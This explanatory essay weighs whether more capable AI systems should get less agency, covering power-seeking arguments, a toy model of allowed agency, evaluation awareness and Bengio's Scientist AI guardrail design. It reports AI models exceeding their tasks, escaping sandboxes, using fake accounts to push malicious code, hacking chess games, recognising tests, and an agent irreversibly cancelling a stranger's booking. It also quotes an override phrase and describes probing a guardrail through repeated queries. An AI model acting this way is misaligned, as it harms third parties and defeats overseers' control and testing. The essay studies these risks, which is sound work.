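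The effect of limiting agency depends on which part the hospital limits. If the system can only answer questions, the manager still has to find someone to delete the records. Taking away tools and unsupervised time therefore weakens both the system and the person who would misuse it, though repairs take longer. The manager benefits most if the hospital removes only the system's tendency to refuse and lets it keep the passwords.

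The developer could instead train the system to refuse orders that seem unethical. That would protect the records, but it would also give the system a veto and the developer a say in how the hospital runs. The same training might make the system wrongly refuse to delete something a patient had a legal right to remove. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about this kind of veto.

The hospital could require a second person, who doesn't report to the manager, to approve every deletion. Then it wouldn't have to rely on the system's values or the manager's. But the second person would have to understand what the system was about to delete, and the hospital may no longer have anyone who could, because it let its engineers go.

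## The argument for giving more capable systems less agency

Limiting an AI system's agency can leave more power with whoever commands it, so the case for doing so rests on how dangerous the system itself could become. Philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have each made parts of that case. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Capable systems that pursue goals usually gain from acquiring power.
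2. Nobody can yet verify which goals such a system has.
3. If a very powerful system has the wrong goals, people may be unable to reverse the damage.
4. Much of the benefit of AI is available from systems with less agency.

The conclusion is that, until researchers can verify a system's goals, owners should give it less agency the more capable it is. The premises support only the weaker claim that owners should give a very capable system less agency than it could use. A less capable system makes more mistakes, so there may be reason to give it even less agency than the very capable one.

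### What a capable system gains from power

The best-known account of the danger is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

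Carlsmith's argument has six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and developers will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive. Some of the flawed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Each step assumes the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply, and six steps at 60% each would give just under 5%. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in April 2021, an estimate he called highly unstable, and at more than 10% by May 2022.

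The reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini note in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* that even a system that only proves theorems could use money to hire research assistants. They also report AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which training and human intentions constrain. For example, a system that only aims to finish today's repairs has little reason to acquire a chip factory.

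In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left this idea too vague. An AI system may have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to. To seek power, it has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to break into a data centre and benefit from it. Even a system that cares about the long term will seek power only if that looks better than its best alternative, given the chance of success, what it would have to do to get the power, and the consequences of failure.

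Suppose an agent would achieve 90% of its goal by obeying, 100% by seizing control of a company's computers, and 0% if it tried to seize control and failed. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If training has also given the agent an aversion to deceiving people that matters as much to it as losing 5% of its goal, the chance has to be above 95%.

The best reason to link agency to capability is that a more capable agent has a better chance of success with the same tools, so its owner has to remove tools or add checks to keep that chance below a given threshold. Carlsmith calls limiting an agent's options in this way *option control* and shaping what it wants *motivation control*. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on extreme versions of each. Societies use both to reduce crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it's wrong.

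The premise is weak for a system that would probably fail to take over the world. The classic argument assumes a system that could do so easily and in many ways, and Tarsney likewise found power-seeking easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach. But systems already try to gain access on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's test, affecting real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

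### Why passing tests doesn't verify a goal

Developers can't read a model's goals directly, so they infer them from its behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding attacks by monsters. It learned to collect shields, which protected it, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where they were useless. As long as there were monsters, nobody watching could have told whether the system was pursuing safety or shields.

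Showing that a model rarely misbehaves also takes many tests. If a model misbehaves with probability m in each independent test, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − m)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that m is below 1 in 100, an evaluator needs about 300 tests without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000, about 30,000. Each new version needs new tests, because its training may have changed its goals. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

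In the abstract of his conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio writes that nobody has solved how to make sure advanced AI will follow instructions, and that deception and self-preservation appear more often as systems get better at reasoning and planning. In an earlier TIME essay, he mentions models that hacked the computer when they detected that they were going to lose at chess. If such behaviour kept becoming more common as systems improved, their goals would become harder to verify just as verifying them became more important.

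### Which mistakes people can reverse

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking systems with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it. A system that benefits from staying in control has a reason to disable whatever would let people correct it, so the damage could become permanent.

No known AI system has permanently escaped human control. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls the year's cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". That seems fair, since agents went far beyond what their developers had permitted, but the developers could still shut them down.

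An AI system could also cause irreversible harm without seeking power. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised the alarm was false. If the response had been automatic, it could have started a nuclear war.

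Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints. Their argument applies to weak systems as well as highly capable ones, so it supports a fixed limit on autonomy more than one that tightens as capability rises.

Owners can also make some mistakes easier to reverse. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore whatever an agent deletes, and a bank can hold large payments for a day. But a hospital can't recall patients' records once an agent has published them. So the hospital could safely let an agent edit files quite freely while giving it almost no freedom to send them.

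### What people would give up

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, plot AI systems on two axes, capability and "Property X". Property X is their name for a cluster of traits they consider dangerous in themselves, including agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. The worst risks come from systems high in both. They compare this to electricity, where the danger comes from generating a lot of it with high carbon emissions. Solving alignment would be like perfect carbon capture. Until someone solves alignment, they want to steer developers towards capable systems with little Property X, much as governments steer power companies towards cleaner sources.

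The comparison makes the switch look too easy. Emissions are an unwanted by-product of generating electricity, but many customers buy an AI system because it can plan and act for them.

Property X also differs from agency because it describes only the system itself, not its tools and permissions, which Matteucci and colleagues treat as part of the system's surroundings. Property X includes planning and strategic awareness, which improve with intelligence. The researchers acknowledge that a more capable system will probably have a better model of the world, which may make it more aware of how to gain power. A developer may therefore be unable to raise capability while keeping Property X low, but an owner can still withhold tools and permissions, such as a password.

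Matteucci and colleagues rate the agency of several systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, gets "none/low" and ChatGPT gets "low/medium". CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, gets "medium", and Gato, a DeepMind model that could do hundreds of different tasks, gets "high". They expect experts to agree closely on such ratings. That is doubtful, because CICERO planned against human opponents while Gato mostly imitated examples, so another expert might easily rate CICERO higher than Gato.

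They expect systems with little Property X to speed up any work where people already make progress, such as drug discovery, diagnosis, fusion power and food production. The losses would be in work that needs a lot of autonomy and long-term planning, including financial strategy, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery.

Limiting agency may hold back scientific discovery less than previously thought. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, needed almost no access to the outside world. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both products took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Owners can keep this kind of benefit if they remove a model's affordances but leave its autonomy alone. A hospital that wants security flaws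 repaired within an hour of discovery needs a model with both, so it can't remove either without losing the benefit.

In his later essay, Carlsmith also expects much useful mental work from systems that have short time horizons or don't aim at real-world results. But he thinks some jobs, such as helping a company grow over the next five years, probably need a longer horizon. The claim that much of the benefit remains when agency is limited is convincing for research and advice, but much less so for jobs whose value comes from acting quickly or pursuing one aim for years.

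### Why competent people get more freedom

People usually get more freedom as they become more competent. A hospital, for example, lets an experienced surgeon operate alone but makes a trainee work under supervision. It therefore seems perverse to give the most capable AI systems the least agency.

A simple model, again meant only as an illustration, shows when each policy makes sense. Let I be a system's capability, with 1 for a basic system. Ordinary mistakes become rarer as capability rises, at a rate of 1/I² per unit of agency. Misaligned actions occur at a rate m, whatever the capability. Each bad action does harm in proportion to I, because a more capable system can do more damage. The harm per unit of agency is then

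I × (1/I² + m) = 1/I + mI

If the owner will accept a total harm of 1, the agency the owner can allow is

A = I/(1 + mI²)

| Capability (I) | Allowed agency, m = 0.01 | Allowed agency, m = 0.0001 | Allowed agency, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

With no misalignment, allowed agency keeps rising with capability, as it does for the surgeon. When m is 0.01, it rises from about 1 to 5 and then falls back to about 1. The peak comes at I = 1/√m, where misaligned actions become as common as ordinary mistakes. Allowed agency rises before the peak because most of the harm comes from incompetence, which greater capability reduces. It falls after the peak because most of the harm then comes from the system competently pursuing the wrong thing.

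Cutting m to 0.0001 raises the allowed agency at a capability of 100 from about 1 to 50, but allowed agency still peaks and then falls as capability increases. The maximum allowed agency is 1/(2√m), so reducing misalignment a hundredfold raises the maximum only tenfold.

These results depend heavily on how mistakes and misalignment change with capability. If ordinary mistakes fell only as 1/I, allowed agency would be 1/(1 + mI), which never rises as capability grows. If misalignment fell as fast as ordinary mistakes, perhaps because more capable models understand instructions better, allowed agency would never fall as capability grows. If misalignment grew with capability, as Bengio's observation suggests, allowed agency would drop more steeply. With m equal to 0.001 × I, for example, allowed agency is 5 at a capability of 10 and 0.1 at 100.

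The argument depends just as much on the limit on harm being fixed. A more capable system presumably does more good, and an owner might accept more harm in return, as people do with cars and medicines. If the limit rose in proportion to capability, allowed agency would level off instead of falling. With m at 0.01, it would be 50 at a capability of 10 and 99 at 100. Raising the limit this way is reasonable for harms that people can repair or compensate, but not for a catastrophe that would permanently end people's ability to correct anything. The case for giving more capable systems *less* agency, and not just limited agency, therefore depends mostly on the premise about irreversible damage.

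Hospitals also have better evidence about surgeons than anyone has about AI systems. A surgeon has a record going back years, and it still applies because she is the same person, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. A surgeon who deliberately harms a patient can also go to prison.

Societies let competent people earn freedom, but within roles whose power others have already limited. A bank doesn't let its best trader approve her own trades, and a head of government faces more formal checks than a clerk does. Carlsmith points out that we don't ask other people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and he doubts that anyone would be.

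### Current evidence on capability and misalignment

Today's models may still be too weak to pose much risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the risk that its models' misalignment would lead to catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

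Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. It now rates the risk as low instead of very low, because the year's incidents left it more uncertain.

In terms of the illustration, the risk is low because I is small, and nobody has shown that m is small. This is weak evidence about the next model. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning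 threshold for automated research.

Other results suggest that misalignment can fall while capability rises. Anthropic says its November model, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding software flaws but less prone to escape from a sandbox in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

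If this improvement carried over to real use, it would support giving the newer model more agency. Reducing m from 0.01 by the same factor, about 12.6, would raise the allowed agency at a capability of 100 from about 1 to 11.

However, Mythos 5.2 often treats its situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), discusses audits in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

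If the model suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios too, and that suspicion always prevented misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate in the other 57% would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. Suspicion would have had to restrain the model in about 92% of scenarios to account for the whole improvement.

That is possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in a test that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this doesn't necessarily change what a model does. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

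The sandbox results are encouraging, but they can't yet justify a large increase in agency. An owner could give the newer model slightly more freedom on easily reversed work and watch whether the lower rate holds. Good behaviour there would be real evidence about ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had a chance to gain much more power.

### Catastrophe without agency

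A catastrophe doesn't require an AI system with any agency, although The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio considers autonomous agents the central threat. People can set the goals and carry out the actions, while a system that only answers questions provides the knowledge they lack. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges by following a plan that people had made. This danger could also arrive sooner than the danger from autonomous agents, since it requires only a capable system and people willing to misuse it.

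In the illustration, misuse adds harm that doesn't depend on the system's agency. If answers alone cause harm of u × I, the owner can allow agency of only

A = (1 − uI)/(1/I + mI)

With u at 0.005 and m at 0.01, the answers of a system with a capability of 100 account for half of the acceptable harm, so its allowed agency falls from about 1 to 0.5. At a capability of 200, the answers account for all of the acceptable harm, and above 200, even reducing agency to zero would not keep the harm acceptable.

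Limits on agency still make many kinds of misuse harder, as they would for the hospital manager who wanted records deleted. But they do little against a group that lacks only one piece of knowledge, like the hackers in Großmann's example.

Stopping that group means controlling who can get which answers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. This keeps some dangerous knowledge from the public, but it also gives the organisations Anthropic chooses to approve an advantage over everyone else.

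## Building capable systems with little agency

Controlling who gets which answers does not stop a system from acting on goals nobody intended. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to build AI systems that know a great deal and reason well but have little agency. The designs differ in what they limit.

| Design | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, which only answers questions | Affordances | Any goals that training created |
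| Tool AI, which shows a person the options | Autonomy | The search for the best option |
| Separate services, each with one bounded task | Each service's autonomy and affordances | Whatever the services can do together |
| Narrow agent | Intelligence and affordances outside one field | Goals and autonomy within that field |
| Scientist AI | Goal-directedness and most affordances | General intelligence |

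### Oracles, tools and services

Early research on AI oracles mostly asked how to contain a superintelligent system that already existed, for example by cutting its network connections and letting it send out only text. Containment removes affordances, but a system that has goals can still pursue those goals by influencing the people who read its answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

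In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which shows users the best route but leaves the driving to them. He called this "tool AI", as opposed to an agent, which would find the route and then drive. Tool AI has almost no autonomy, because nothing happens until a person acts. But this limit protects people only if they can judge what the tool shows them, which is easy for a route but hard for a business plan hundreds of pages long.

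The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get very capable, general AI from a collection of separate services instead of a single general agent. Each service would do one bounded task with limited time and resources, then stop. One might translate a document, another design a circuit and a third test the design. Services could even automate AI research without any of them having long-term aims.

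However, people will want to connect the services. Suppose the hospital uses one service to find flaws in its software, another to write repairs, a third to test them and a fourth to install them. If a program runs all four in a loop without anyone's approval, the hospital has rebuilt its live deployment. Separation still helps, because only the fourth service needs the passwords and engineers can inspect what passes between the services. It helps much less if the services can communicate in other ways, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did through a shared software store.

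Designers can also let a system act freely but only in one field. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a narrow agent on limited data, or using a general model to teach a smaller one a single skill. A self-driving car, for example, needs knowledge of roads but not of banking. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might still collude. The approach also works badly for fields that give access to many others, such as programming, because a program can send emails, move money or control a power station.

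### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is more ambitious than these designs because it is meant to have no goals, even though its knowledge might eventually exceed any person's. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

Bengio and colleagues' proposal, published earlier that year, has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. They compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page, but which takes a large neural network to play well. A program given the rules can generate endless practice games. In the same way, good theories of the world could generate practice questions for the inference machine, which would then need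 less real data.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design's main component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Before training, a process called *contextualisation* rewrites the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so if many web pages call a product safe, the model becomes more likely to call it safe too. Contextualisation would instead record that a certain company said on a certain date that its product was safe. Similarly, a threat becomes a record that someone made a threat. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proved statements count as facts. This is meant to teach the Predictor to explain human lies and ambitions, but not to produce them.

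Whether the product is safe becomes a *latent variable*, which the Predictor has to infer because nobody observed it directly. Suppose the chance of safety is 50% before anyone comments. The company would certainly call a safe product safe, and would call an unsafe one safe 80% of the time, so its statement raises the chance only to 56%. Suppose also that an independent laboratory would pass 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If this product passes, the chance rises from 56% to 92%. The laboratory's statement is much better evidence than the company's, even if they used the same words.

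Combining all the evidence in this way gives a probability called the *Bayesian posterior*. It averages over every theory that fits the data, and gives simpler theories more weight. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data on a new drug equally well, but one puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% and the other at 40%. Ordinary training might settle on the first theory by accident. The posterior is about 20%, which is high enough to make a doctor stop and check.

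Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because there are too many theories, so the Predictor approximates it. Its training score is perfect only if all its answers match the posterior. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each step, and the system averages over several explanations. This resembles the written reasoning of today's language models, except that every step has a probability and training penalises steps that are inconsistent with one another.

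### The guardrail

The scaffold around the Predictor, rather than the Predictor itself, controls whether users see an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of serious harm if the user sees it and if they don't. If releasing the figure would bring the chance of harm to 30%, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

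Bengio and colleagues compare the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. This makes the guardrail strict about rare disasters, because an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million doubles the odds even though the risk remains tiny.

However, refusing to answer can also reveal information. If the system returns "2%" for procedures that don't work and "noprediction" for those that might, a user can find the dangerous ones by asking about many procedures. The check evaluates one answer at a time, so it could miss this. The scaffold would be safer if it refused every question about making toxins.

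Harm can also build up gradually. If the guardrail allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by up to 5%, a hundred answers that each raise them by 4% could together raise them about fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say a real deployment would need to limit the total risk. They suggest giving the system a risk budget but leave the details to future work.

The Predictor could also check the actions of other AI systems. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a patch for a software flaw. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold would then allow the patch, refer the decision to a person or substitute a safer action. Lu and Bengio treat this check as one of several safeguards, including restricted permissions and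 monitoring that the agent can't detect.

They also describe a case that shows why the choice of harms on the list matters. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man asked it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. A guardrail that checked only for deaths, crimes and large financial losses might well have allowed the cancellation.

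### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can be accurate and still manipulate events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. The prediction is correct because the player could influence the result and had a reason to do so.

Scientist AI is meant to give its Predictor no reason to influence the world through its answers. Its training is meant to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The training score depends only on a fixed set of data. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asks, but it doesn't get a better score for causing them.

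Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine swapping possible futures with one another, without changing the past, so that every future trades places with one that was equally likely at the outset. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if this never changes its answers:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and σy and σx are what they become after the swap σ.

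The paper gives an example of what this rules out. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and its chance of moving up is whatever the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. If the predictor publishes 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10, every forecast is exactly right, but together the forecasts keep pulling the number towards 10.

Swapping up and down turns 5 into −5, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give moving up from 5 the same probability as moving down from −5. To steer the number to 10, it would have to push the number up from both places, which it therefore can't do. It could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is, so the condition doesn't rule out every hidden aim.

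Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of the finished Predictor, because any imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors. They admit that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour. A business may also find it hard to maintain. The rules forbid choosing between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release, but a company that drops a version because customers disliked its answers breaks this rule. Over many versions, this could favour predictors that tell customers what they want to hear.

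### The safety bound

Training that never rewards a predictor for influencing the world might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

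The proof sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. In each group, some fraction would be dangerous even before training. Let R be the largest such fraction, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the fraction in any group. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies the chance of getting a dangerous one by at most 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by 100 million, the limit rises to 10%, which is too high to be reassuring.

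The argument that R is small concerns harms that require many coordinated mistakes. For example, the Predictor might act as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could slowly damage its users. Seriously harming 100 people might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

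Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors underestimate the harm of flattery, and the chatbot flatters everyone. Those predictors would make all 10,000 mistakes together, so R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if the mistakes that matter barely affect the training score.

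The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards harmful effects, training can favour dangerous predictors only through accidental links with something it does reward. This is plausible, but nobody can directly calculate R or C. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

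Once C and R are given, the proof is a short calculation, so the bound is only as convincing as the arguments for these two numbers. It is mainly useful for identifying what researchers need to establish. Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor would approach the true posterior, so the system would be safe if a guardrail using the true posterior were safe. But this argument applies only to the end of training, and it assumes that such a guardrail would be safe.

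### What the argument leaves out and what exists

The bound covers only harm from hidden goals or similarly coordinated errors in the Predictor, not mistakes due to missing data or limited computing power. When doctors began prescribing thalidomide in the 1950s, they didn't know it caused birth defects. A perfect Predictor with the same data might have given an uncertain prediction about the drug, but it couldn't have determined that the drug caused birth defects.

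Bengio and colleagues also set aside deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, harms the designers didn't think to specify, rigged data, and interactions between several Predictors. Agents built on top of the Predictor would need a separate safety argument. They expect some protection from hostile instructions hidden in text, since "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as something that someone wrote. An attacker who could corrupt the contextualisation process might get around this.

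So far, Scientist AI is mostly a design. The 2026 paper describes what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves experimental tests to future work. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as something researchers were building.

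LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Predictor, but it includes an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes switch off signals this way during training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. That would make its good behaviour in training harder to trust. This is a reason to want something like Scientist AI, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

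In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails. A successful guardrail would be useful, but the theorem in the 2026 safety argument wouldn't cover it. That argument assumes a Predictor trained from scratch on contextualised data, whereas existing language models have already learned to imitate people. The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that have far more money.

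### How a predictor could become an agent

Very little software is needed to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, have a program carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. Bengio and colleagues recognised this danger in the 2025 proposal. They answered that the goal would then be in the scaffold, where people can read it, and that the guardrail could check every step.

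That is an improvement over a goal hidden in billions of numbers. But people can't tell from a readable goal such as "increase sales" which plan the system will choose, and someone who steals a copy of the Predictor could leave out the guardrail. An agent that can keep trying may also get past a guardrail, even one that isn't deceptive. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 300 different harmful actions has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. A scaffold should therefore stop the agent or call a person after a few refusals, instead of letting it keep trying.

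Some critics think the distinction between predictors and agents is largely a matter of labels. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning. But a developer could train a system to classify chess moves by quality and play the move it rated highest. The system would be the same whether people called its outputs classifications or moves.

The difference appears when the operator changes how he uses the ratings. Suppose he announces that he will play the move with the *lowest* rating. A system that wanted White to win would now give White's best move the lowest rating. An honest classifier would give the same ratings as before, because they depend on the position and not on how they will be used. Both systems can play chess, but only the first would work against an operator who tried to make it lose.

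Many systems fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a developer could train a system to raise a company's share price over several years, with constant feedback from the market. At the other, the training score would depend only on a fixed dataset. Training near the second extreme probably produces less agency for a given amount of computing power. Developers may use more computing power to make up for any lost capability, which could bring back some of the agency, but nobody has measured the combined effect.

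Even honest answers can influence events. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can help cause one. The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes any incentive to influence people, but the forecast may become wrong once published. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold look for forecasts that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses between them by a published rule, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. This gives whoever writes the rule, rather than the Predictor, a great deal of influence over the outcome.

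Contradictory questions create a similar problem. If a question assumes something impossible, probability theory doesn't give a single right answer, so training can't either. A hidden goal could then affect the answer without making it less accurate. The 2025 proposal therefore has the guardrail reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

A deeper worry is that a system that models human schemers in detail might start scheming itself, or that its best theory of the world might contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that including an agenda makes a theory longer to describe, and that each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. They also expect such a theory to predict the data worse, because planning would take up some of its limited computing power.

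This reply is strong only if the agenda doesn't improve predictions. There is no particular reason to expect a hidden agenda to improve them, but even a small improvement could outweigh the penalty for extra complexity. If a theory with ten extra bits made each of 10,000 records just 0.1% more probable, it would gain a factor of about 22,000 and easily overcome the penalty. The 2026 paper also accepts that the Predictor's internal workings could contain beliefs it can't put into words. It argues that a schemer hidden there would have to make many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the two numbers in the safety bound.

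### The strong tools hypothesis

Scientist AI is one attempt to build what the Delegation Risk Framework calls a strong tool. *The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, a page on the framework's website, defines this as a system that can do many difficult tasks but doesn't consistently pursue goals or plan far ahead. The hypothesis is that people can build such systems. If they can, they might get most of the benefits of advanced AI without first solving alignment.

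The page's best evidence that capable systems can have little agency is that some already exist. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, does work that would take people years, yet few people would call it an agent. On the site's agency scale, compilers score about 0.05, Google Search 0.1 and translation systems 0.2. Such tools typically treat each request separately, take their goals from the user and can do little except return a result.

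Search engines are a less convincing example, because one that learns from clicks is learning from the effects of its own outputs, which consequence-invariance forbids. Even if it answers each request separately, it could learn to influence its users by showing them whatever keeps them clicking. Yet the page says the system has low agency partly because user behaviour defines what counts as a relevant result.

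One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that difficult tasks may require planning. Another is that choosing between tools already requires some idea of what the user wants to achieve. Agency also rises with capability in the page's chart of existing systems, from search engines through GPT-3 and Claude to agents based on GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because the chart has only four points, all based on estimates. Developers also deliberately made some of the later systems more agentic, and the chart can't show whether greater capability required this.

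A better test would have one model attempt the same tasks in three ways: answering a single question, working in a loop with a person approving each step, and working in the loop alone. The differences in success would show which tasks need more than a single answer and which need autonomy. Isolating the effect of goal-directedness would require a second model with similar knowledge but different training, and no one has yet built a Predictor that could serve as that model.

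### Which achievements of 2026 needed agents

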